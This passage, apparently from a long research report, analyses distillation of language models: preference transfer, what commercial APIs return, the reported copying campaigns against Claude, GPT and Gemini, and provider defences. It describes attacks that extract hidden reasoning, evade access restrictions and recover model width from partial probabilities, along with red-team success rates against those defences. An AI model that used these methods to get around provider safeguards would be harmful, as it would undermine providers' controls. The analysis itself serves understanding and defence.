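| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer through numbers is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting model, but it can occur without one. The largest effects between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Someone copying a commercial model would rarely start from the same weights.

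In the probability experiments, students continued ordinary documents, and the teacher supplied its full vector of next-token probabilities at every position. Tang and colleagues screened the text for the animal and related words. The preference transferred more consistently and with less training than it did through numbers, and students that shared a starting model with the teacher had no consistent advantage. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

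Much of this transfer occurred because the vectors contained the teacher's raised probability for the animal's name, even though the text didn't mention the animal. Words related to the animal appeared in the biased teacher's top 10 more than a hundred times as often as in the original model's. When Tang and colleagues trained students on top-10 lists and removed animal names from the loss, transfer dropped sharply. Some transfer remained when teacher and student came from the same model, but almost none passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

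Sampled numbers carried the preference less directly. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the teacher's sequences with independent random draws that matched only how often the teacher began with each number. These artificial sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. The signal can therefore be in the frequencies of individual numbers or in their arrangement, depending on the model.

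### The training signal or the amount of data

Tang and colleagues' two sets of experiments differed in more than whether the student learned from probabilities or sampled text. They also differed in the kind of text used (numbers or ordinary prose), in which model wrote it (the teacher or the student), and, in the main experiments, in how the teachers were given their preferences. When both sets used teachers trained on the same kind of preference prompts, learning from probabilities still took fewer training steps, but the two sets still used different text.

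The amount of distinct text seems to matter little when the student trains on the probability vectors. A few hundred text samples, reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 samples did. Each position in those samples supplied more than 50,000 probabilities, including the animal's, so even a small file contained a lot of information about the teacher's preference.

With sampled text, the probability the teacher gives the animal's name has to affect the frequencies or order of other tokens, and more text would allow a more precise measurement of that effect. If noise is the main obstacle, training on enough sampled text should transmit about as much as training on probabilities. But if filtering has removed every sample that names the animal, the student can learn about that probability only through weights the name shares with other tokens, however much filtered text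 it sees.

Anshumann and colleagues keep the text fixed and replace each probability vector with tokens sampled repeatedly from it. Their method could separate these explanations. Researchers could apply it to planted biases and hidden preferences, with and without the trait's own tokens among the samples, to measure how many samples it takes to match the effect of a full vector.

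## What commercial APIs reveal and what has been withdrawn

OpenAI returns no log-probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 as its most capable model. Developers report that Google's Gemini 3 models return none either, and Anthropic has reportedly never offered them. All three companies still sell their models' answers, so someone distilling a model can train on that text. The restrictions rule out methods in which the teacher scores text or continues text it didn't write. When a model reasons before it answers, the providers also hide most of what it writes.

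### What each provider returns

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's main interfaces, describes an option that returns the log-probability of each token in the answer, and up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The page lists no option for scoring text that the customer supplies, so someone training a student model can't get the teacher's probability for the student's answer. Customers can include earlier assistant messages in a conversation, but the page documents no way to make the model continue a partly written message.

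Even these options work only with some models and settings. OpenAI's reasoning models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much hidden reasoning they write before answering. On many of these models, the lowest setting is "none", which turns reasoning off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 returns log-probabilities only at "none", and the original GPT-5 models reject requests for them. The November 2026 version of *Using GPT-6* applies the same rule to newer models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have the "none" setting, so customers can't get log-probabilities from them. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for Astra and adds that customers can't change its temperature. The changelog's entry for GPT-6.2, released in November, doesn't mention log-probabilities.

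OpenAI's API doesn't always behave as documented. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. They usually got the log-probability of the token the model had chosen, but asking for two or more alternatives often caused a server error. One of the failing models later returned all 20 alternatives. The errors may simply have been bugs.

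Google added log-probabilities relatively late. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with 1 to 20 alternatives per position. An earlier version was barely usable; *Get logprobs at output token level* describes a developer using Gemini 1.5 who reached a daily limit after three requests.

Newer Gemini models seem to have stopped returning log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that neither model returned them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. An unattributed reply on Google's forum said this was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers said the feature had stopped working from one day to the next, and one said it had stopped on Gemini 2.5 too. Another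 developer, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, found no fields for log-probabilities in Google's newer interface. These reports are forum posts, and Google Cloud's reference for the older interface still describes fields for an answer's average log-probability and for the log-probabilities of individual tokens.

The evidence on Anthropic comes from an article on API restrictions, reposted by the publisher O'Reilly, which reports that Anthropic has never returned log-probabilities. Anthropic did let customers write the beginning of the model's answer (prefilling), but ended this for new models starting with Claude 4.6. The article isn't reliable on every detail, since it also claims that OpenAI provides no log-probabilities for any GPT-5 model, which contradicts OpenAI's own guide to GPT-5.2.

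According to the same article, all three companies show customers only summaries of their models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* confirms that customers can't see the reasoning tokens, although they are charged for them and can see how many there were. In some configurations, the API returns the reasoning in encrypted form. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to send these encrypted items back with later requests, so that the model can use its earlier reasoning.

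These API restrictions don't apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model. That person can compute the full next-token probability vector after any prefix, score any text, continue any partly written answer and read all the model's reasoning. A company that hosts the same model may return less through its API, but this restricts only customers who can't run the model themselves.

| Date and evidence | Models | Log-probabilities | Reasoning text | Source |
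|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, announcement | Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI | Chosen token and up to 20 alternatives | Summary | Dong, O’Reilly |
| August 2025 release | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | None | Summary | OpenAI, O’Reilly |
| December 2025 release | GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off | Summary | OpenAI, O’Reilly |
| November 2026, guide | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off | Hidden | OpenAI |
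| November 2026, guide | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Hidden | OpenAI |
| 2026, forum posts | Gemini 3 and later | None | Summary | J_Kvt, O’Reilly |
| 2026, article | Claude | None | Summary for newer models | O’Reilly |
| Any date | Open-weight models run by the user | Full vector | Complete | |

OpenAI's documentation and the reply on Google's forum give no reason for withdrawing log-probabilities. The article O'Reilly reposted links the missing log-probabilities and hidden reasoning to the risk of distillation, and says the companies reportedly also hide reasoning so that models can reason without censorship. These explanations come from the article, not from company statements.

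### How partial probabilities leaked more than intended

A top-k limit keeps the rest of the probability vector private only if nothing else in the API reveals it. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues and, separately, Finlayson and colleagues showed that users could combine partial probabilities with other API controls to learn far more than providers intended, including a model's hidden width (the number of values in its final hidden state).

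The width can leak because the logits are the final hidden state multiplied by a fixed matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the hidden state has 4,096 values and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so every logit vector is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 vectors. Someone who collects enough full logit vectors can normally find the model's width by computing the rank of the collection, without seeing any weights.

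This property is weaker than the low logit rank that Golowich and colleagues studied. It holds for any model that computes its logits this way, but it concerns only the next token, so it doesn't imply that a short list of numbers captures everything about a prefix that affects later text.

Providers changed their APIs after these results. Knowing a teacher's width helps little in training a student, but someone who can recover full probability vectors through a top-k interface effectively has the highest level of access. Judging what an API reveals therefore requires considering its features together.

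### Which training methods each restriction affects

Most restrictions move a copier down the ladder of access but leave ordinary training on the teacher's text untouched.

| Restriction | Access that remains | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the top 20 tokens | Top-k | Word-level distillation loses the tail of the vector |
| No scoring of supplied text | Top-k, on text the teacher writes | Rules out on-policy distillation with the teacher's log-probabilities, unless the copier can fix prefixes |
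| No log-probabilities | Samples only | Also rules out word-level distillation |
| No partly written answers | Complete answers | Rules out repeated sampling in mid-answer and teacher continuations of the student's text |
| Hidden reasoning | Complete answers without the reasoning | Rules out training on the reasoning and makes each visible token more expensive |
| Fixed temperature | The same as before | Changes the distribution the student copies, unless the fixed temperature is the one the copier wanted |

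A copier can have GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off (second row) write an answer, collect 20 log-probabilities at each position and use them for word-level distillation on that answer. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, cutting the probability vector to 20 tokens loses little. But the copier can't get the same list for a web page or the student model's answer, because the API reports probabilities only for text that GPT-6 Luna is writing.

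Some developers found that an API returned only the log-probability of each chosen token. Someone copying the model through such an API would have the intermediate kind of data that Zhao and Zhu analysed, which is more useful than samples alone if the training uses a suitable loss.

Losing log-probabilities for the teacher's own text probably makes relatively little difference to a copier, since full vectors added only one or two points in mathematics and programming in Wang and colleagues' matched comparisons. Losing the ability to score a student's text could matter more, because the copier can no longer use the teacher's log-probabilities for on-policy distillation, which reduces computation by an estimated factor of 9 to 30. A discriminator can only partly replace those log-probabilities.

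Sampling can replace missing probabilities only where the copier can return to the same prefix. With a chat interface and reasoning switched off, that is easy for the first token of the answer. The prompt is fixed, and OpenAI's reference page allows up to 128 answers per request. Later positions get harder quickly. Suppose every token of a particular 20-token opening has a probability of 0.7. The teacher writes that exact opening with probability

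$$0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$$

or about once in 1,250 answers. Collecting 50 samples of the next token would take about 63,000 answers, compared with 50 requests if the copier could supply the opening. For a 100-token opening, the probability is about $3\times10^{-16}$, so the copier would never see it twice. Openings made mostly of near-certain tokens recur more often, but there the teacher's next choice is usually less informative too.

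Before it was withdrawn, prefilling let a copier start from a partly written answer, including one written by the student, and sample the teacher's continuation. Pasting the student's text into the prompt and asking for a continuation isn't equivalent, because the model then continues a different prefix and may treat the text differently. Sampling from chosen prefixes also makes noisy parity and every low-rank distribution efficiently learnable without probabilities. No one has measured how much losing this ability hurts real copiers.

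A limit on the number of requests leaves the copier with the same kind of access but less data. The Gemini 1.5 developer limited to three requests with log-probabilities a day could inspect a few answers but could not have built a training set.

Hidden reasoning also raises the price of text. GPT-6 Sol costs $10 per million output tokens, so 200,000 answers of 500 tokens each cost $1,000 before any reasoning. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them per response. If each answer needs 5,000 reasoning tokens, the total rises to $11,000, of which $10,000 pays for text the copier never sees.

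### What hidden reasoning does to an answer's probability

Hidden reasoning also changes what a returned log-probability means. Let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ the hidden reasoning and $y$ the visible answer. The model first draws $r$ and then draws $y$ given $r$, so the probability that a customer receives answer $y$ is

$$q(y\mid x) = \sum_r q(r\mid x)\,q(y\mid x,r)$$

An answer's probability given the prompt alone is a sum over every chain of reasoning the model could write, and there are too many to enumerate. An API that returned the answer's log-probability after one run would only give $\log q(y\mid x,r)$, the log-probability of the answer $y$ given both the prompt $x$ and the one chain $r$ that the model wrote.

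Suppose a teacher is unsure whether the answer to a problem is 12 or 15. It settles the question while reasoning, and then almost always writes the answer that it reached:

| Hidden reasoning | How often | Probability of writing 12 | Probability of writing 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 12 | 70% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Reaches 15 | 30% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Overall | | 0.696 | 0.304 |

A customer who receives the answer 12 will nearly always see a reported probability of 0.99, although the model gives that answer only about 70% of the time. The reported probability is higher because the model settles on an answer before it writes the first visible token.

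The error has a consistent direction. For answers the model wrote itself, averaging the reported log-probability over the chains that could have produced the answer $y$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim q(r\mid x,y)}\big[\log q(y\mid x,r)\big] = \log q(y\mid x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(r\mid x,y)\,\|\,q(r\mid x)\big)$$

The reported log-probabilities are too high on average. By Bayes' rule, $q(y\mid x,r)/q(y\mid x)$ equals $q(r\mid x,y)/q(r\mid x)$. The average log of this ratio, over reasoning $r$ that leads to answer $y$, is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The reported values are correct only if the answer gives no information about the reasoning. For the answer 12, the average reported log-probability is −0.03, while the true value is −0.36.

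For answers written by a student, the error goes the other way. If an API let the teacher reason about the prompt and then scored a copier's answer of 15, the teacher would reach 12 in 70% of runs and give the copier's answer a log-probability of −4.61. In the other 30%, it would reach 15 and give −0.01. The average is −3.23, but the true value is −1.19, so on-policy distillation would penalise this answer much too heavily. Averaging the probabilities over many runs before taking the logarithm would approach the right value, but each run requires a new chain of reasoning.

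Sampled answers don't have this problem. The model samples a chain and then an answer, and discarding the chain leaves an answer that follows $q(y\mid x)$ exactly. In the example, 69.6% of the answers will be 12, whatever probability the model assigned to each answer as it wrote it. Sequence-level distillation therefore trains the student toward the right distribution over visible answers, as long as the provider hasn't altered the answers after sampling.

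Probability vectors returned after hidden reasoning could also serve as training targets. At any visible prefix, they average to the correct vector over all the reasoning chains that could have led there, but each one is nearly as noisy as a single sampled token. In the example, the mean squared error is 0.40 for one vector and 0.42 for one sampled answer, so one vector is about as accurate as the average of 1.05 samples. Without hidden reasoning, one vector would have been exact. A copier gains less from the answer's probabilities the more completely the model settles its answer while reasoning.

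OpenAI thus permits log-probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none", where they describe the visible answer directly. Someone distilling the model at this setting gets valid probabilities for how it answers without reasoning. These may be very different from its probabilities at high effort, and are often less useful to copy.

A provider that trains its own student doesn't face these difficulties, because it can treat the reasoning and the answer as one long text. The reverse KL for the two together is

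$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(r,y\mid x)\,\|\,q(r,y\mid x)\big) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,q(y\mid x)\big)$$

so a student that matches the teacher on the combined text also matches its visible answers. Every reasoning token provides a training signal as well.

For someone copying a model, losing access to its reasoning tokens may matter more than losing the probabilities. DeepSeek's students were trained on R1's complete written reasoning. A student trained only on answers has to learn the steps between a hard problem and a short result without examples of them. The summaries that providers show are a partial substitute. A student trained on them learns to match the distribution of summaries, which may leave out the steps it most needs to learn.

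### What legitimate users lose

Most uses of log-probabilities do not involve copying a model. Dong recommends them for deciding when a person should check an automatic classification. In one example, Gemini labels the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as neutral with a log-probability of −0.0214, which is a probability of 0.979. "Positive" gets 0.008 and "negative" 0.004. A company could accept labels with a probability above a threshold such as 0.9 and send the rest to a person, or flag cases where the top two labels have similar probabilities. Dong also uses log-probabilities to suggest the next word as someone types and to check whether retrieved documents support an answer.

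Developers have lost some of these uses. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer had to stop using log-probabilities to measure confidence in answers based on retrieved documents after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. The usual substitute is to ask the same question repeatedly. If a model gives a certain answer 90% of the time, estimating that rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points takes about 100 requests. At GPT-6 Sol's price, with 5,000 reasoning tokens per request, that costs about $5 for a single classification.

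For a model that reasons before answering, repeated sampling estimates how often the model gives each answer. In the earlier example, it would show that the teacher answers 12 about 70% of the time, while a log-probability from one run would suggest 99%. Restoring log-probabilities for reasoning models would therefore not fully restore this kind of confidence estimate. Repeated sampling still measures only how consistent the model is, and a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

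The article that O'Reilly reposted lists other problems caused by these restrictions. A list of 20 tokens may be too short for a classifier with many categories. Without prefilling, a developer can't set the opening words of an answer, or keep the good half of an answer and have the model rewrite the rest. Without the full reasoning, it is harder to tell whether a wrong answer came from a misunderstood question or from a mistake in a later step. According to the article, prefilling can make a model easier to manipulate, but providers could use the same kinds of filters they already apply to prompts.

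These restrictions also make auditing harder. Customers may want to check that a provider is serving the model it advertises, and not a cheaper or faulty version. Price and colleagues point out that benchmark accuracy is a poor test of this, because two models can get similar scores while differing substantially in style, length or quality.

Log-probabilities allow a finer comparison, even when the server adds noise. Price and colleagues ran the same model with several versions of the code that computes attention. For two pairs of setups, the log-probabilities differed by similar amounts from one query to the next, so single queries couldn't tell the pairs apart. By averaging repeated queries, they found that one pair was running the same code and that the other produced outputs that really differed.

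Their slower method, which uses only sampled tokens, still needs prefix control. A customer who gets neither log-probabilities nor prefix control can use neither method and has to compare complete answers. Statistical tests exist for this, but Price and colleagues cite later work that found one of them less effective at detecting subtle changes, such as running the model at lower numerical precision or substituting another model only part of the time.

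## What known copying campaigns collected

Companies accused of copying American language models collected large amounts of text, including answers, written reasoning, grades and tasks for further training. An industry group's list of copying methods includes none that uses log-probabilities. However, the best-documented campaigns targeted Claude, which has reportedly never returned log-probabilities, so the omission is weaker evidence against their value than it seems.

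### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) breaks the total down by company. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. The last column applies these averages to each company's exchanges.

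| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Tokens at the average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision | 32–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 122–325 billion |

CNAS writes that the extracted text, even divided among the three companies, would exceed DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data by orders of magnitude. The research group Epoch AI puts that dataset at 6.4 billion tokens. MiniMax's total would be 19 to 51 times as large and Moonshot's 5 to 13 times, but DeepSeek's would be smaller.

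An exchange is also not the same as a training example. DeepSeek used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers against a rubric, and Anthropic says copiers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic says it identified the companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That is consistent with wanting to copy the best available model, although ordinary customers switch to new models too.

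Google reported more than 100,000 requests to Gemini in a single copying campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that began in early July and targeted hidden reasoning. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or reach stored conversations. A report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), gives a peak of 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, a count that includes failed attempts. OpenAI attributes the core of the operation to people connected with Moonshot.

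Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, widened the accusations that same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. For example, they say Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

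The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources. Anyone can download that model's weights, so Moonshot could have computed its full probability vectors without using an API.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September. It said they had no factual or legal basis and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic and the US agencies also call distillation legitimate in general, but they object to copying without permission, through fraudulent accounts and in breach of the terms of use.

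Some people in China's AI sector have been more critical. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and interprets "shortcuts" as distillation.

### Text, grades and filtered data

In its February 2026 brief *Adversarial Distillation*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes the first five methods in this table. CNAS adds the sixth.

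| Method | What the copier receives | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning extraction | The teacher's written reasoning | Text for the student to imitate |
| Critiques | Corrections to reasoning the copier supplies | Clues to how the teacher solves problems |
| Grading | Scores and the reasons for them | Rewards for reinforcement learning, or reasoning to imitate |
| Discriminator training | The teacher's answers to the student's prompts | A learned score for the student's answers |
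| Synthetic data | Answers to selected prompts | Text for the student to imitate |
| Data cleaning | Judgements about which examples to keep | A better training file |

All of these require only the teacher's text. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a teacher's internal probabilities only when it describes authorised distillation, such as a company copying its own model.

Claude's copiers could not collect log-probabilities, so their use of text doesn't show which they would have preferred. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are more informative cases because their APIs did return log-probabilities. The advisory lists both as sources for Moonshot, and the agencies say Moonshot took skills and training data, such as software engineering and mathematics. That suggests text was valuable even where log-probabilities were available. But the agencies had little reason to record whether a request for text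 also asked for log-probabilities.

Unlike both forms of distillation, grading and data cleaning can benefit a student that never trains on a sentence the teacher wrote. The student therefore has no particular reason to end up with the teacher's probabilities, and the KL divergence between the two models would be a poor measure of what the copier gained. According to 日本時事新聞, the version of OpenAI's terms that took effect on 20 November 2026 forbids using its models to grade answers or select data for a competing model, as well as to write training text.

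### The June 2026 dispute

In June 2026, the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo said that distillation through an API is impossible. Lambert and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the claim relies on a narrow definition of distillation.

The disagreement is partly over what "distillation" means. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum use the term for training on another model's outputs, which anyone who can buy a model's answers can do. If it instead means matching the teacher's probability vectors, nobody can distill a model through an API that returns no probabilities.

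Even under the narrow definition, calling distillation "impossible" is too strong for APIs that still return log-probabilities, such as GPT-6 Luna's with reasoning off. The two definitions also describe closely related training, since a student trained on sampled text has, on average, the same target as one trained on the probabilities.

DeepSeek's student models learned a skill from text alone, but that text included R1's complete reasoning. Someone copying Claude or GPT normally sees only a summary of the model's reasoning, and may not get results as good from the same number of answers.

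The benefit also varies by skill, and Lambert calls it "very jagged" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A lab without a full training process for a skill can improve greatly by quickly collecting data from the model that is best at it. Lambert thinks most distillation is more mundane, with developers using many tokens to process and refine data they already have.

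### Full reasoning against summaries

Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured how much worse a student model does when it learns from summaries of the teacher's reasoning instead of the exact text. OpenAI published its results in November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, under a heading about protecting exact reasoning for cybersecurity.

The teacher, a model of about GPT-6 Astra's ability, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. Two students started from the same model. One trained on the summaries users can see and the other on the full reasoning, and both then had a small amount of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 gives their scores on two cybersecurity tests. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers.

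| Stage and reasoning budget | Test | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| Before reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| After reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6% | 38.4% |
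| After reinforcement learning, about 16,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 18.0% | 13.6% |

With the largest budget, the student trained on full reasoning did better than the one trained on summaries on both tests, before and after reinforcement learning. With a small budget, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, possibly because it had learned to write briefly, while the other used up its budget on long reasoning before it finished.

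On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning made a larger difference than the choice of training text. It raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29 points, whereas the student trained on full reasoning had led by 12 points beforehand. A copier with only summaries can therefore make up much of the loss through reinforcement learning, at least on this test. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly suggests that approximate reasoning may be enough for a student that goes through further reinforcement learning.

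Anthropic found a similar gap in programming. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. Using summaries instead of full reasoning therefore lowered the score by 8.6 points. Measuring how much the student learned from either kind of text would also require its score before training.

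Full reasoning is usually much longer than a summary, so students may learn more from it partly because it contains more text. Both companies compared two kinds of text, so their results don't show how much the teacher's probabilities would have added to either.

### Defences against collecting text

Providers have concentrated on protecting reasoning text because it is so useful to a student. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The company's fuller wording, in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), refers to the number of reasoning tokens extracted, so the figure doesn't show whether copiers also collected fewer ordinary answers.

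Zhao and Zhu's rates for a lookup table imply that losing 90% of the sampled tokens would roughly triple a student's error, or increase it up to tenfold if the teacher is nearly deterministic. These rates are only a rough guide for a language model.

To defend against copying, Anthropic restricts how customers can reuse hidden reasoning, runs classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began. The classifiers block fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, but Anthropic charges for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake. It also says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers.

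OpenAI tested its own defences with AI attackers that could see only what an outside user sees. 日本時事新聞 reports these average success rates:

| Reasoning the attacker sought | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra with newer defences |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Both the model and its defences changed between the two columns, so the improvement can't be credited to either alone. OpenAI also bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, but doesn't report what share of legitimate requests it blocks.

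The new protections affect ordinary developers. OpenAI's newer models discard their hidden reasoning when a developer's program changes an earlier part of the conversation, for example to shorten it. The model must then reason again, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. O'Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the tokens are often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

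The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. A student would then train toward the altered distribution instead of the original model's. A legitimate customer suspected by mistake would also get altered answers, probably without knowing it.

No current defence works against every form of copying. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) benchmarked several defences and found that those that harmed student models trained in one way often had little effect on student models trained in another.

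### Measuring the contribution to a model

The companies and governments that describe these campaigns have their own interests at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and both use the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. The Chinese government has an interest in defending its industry. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that Anthropic released a policy paper highlighting the issue during President Trump's trip to China in May 2026, and argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes before they adopt new restrictions.

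CNAS favours quick action against distillation but explains why nobody can isolate how much distillation contributed to a particular Chinese model. Testing this directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. Outside researchers have neither the developer's starting model nor its private training data, and the copied data is scattered across the records of several American companies. Even if researchers had all of these, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

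CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on tests of abstract reasoning. This pattern could result from distillation, if technical skills are easier to copy, or from a decision to spend limited computing power on commercially useful skills, so benchmark scores alone don't show that distillation occurred.

CNAS also argues that the companies would be making a serious strategic mistake if distillation were not helping them. The companies' effort is good evidence that they expected a benefit, but not of how large the benefit was or how much of it they could have got from their own models or from open ones.

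Writing style provides some evidence that doesn't depend on the providers' records. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked three language models to identify the author of a text. All three attributed nearly all text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to Claude. The detector Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified most text from the earlier Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, so Kimi's style appears to have changed with K3. This fits Anthropic's report of a Moonshot campaign between May and July 2026.

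The same test's results match the reports about Alibaba less closely. Anthropic says Alibaba held more exchanges with Claude than any other laboratory and used them to train Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7. Yet Fable 5.2 correctly attributed most text from the three releases before Qwen3.8 to Qwen. It attributed most text from both Qwen3.8 27B and Grok 4.7 to GPT. A model can pick up another's style from public web pages or shared datasets. A student may also show little of its teacher's style if the developer used the teacher mainly for grading or data cleaning.
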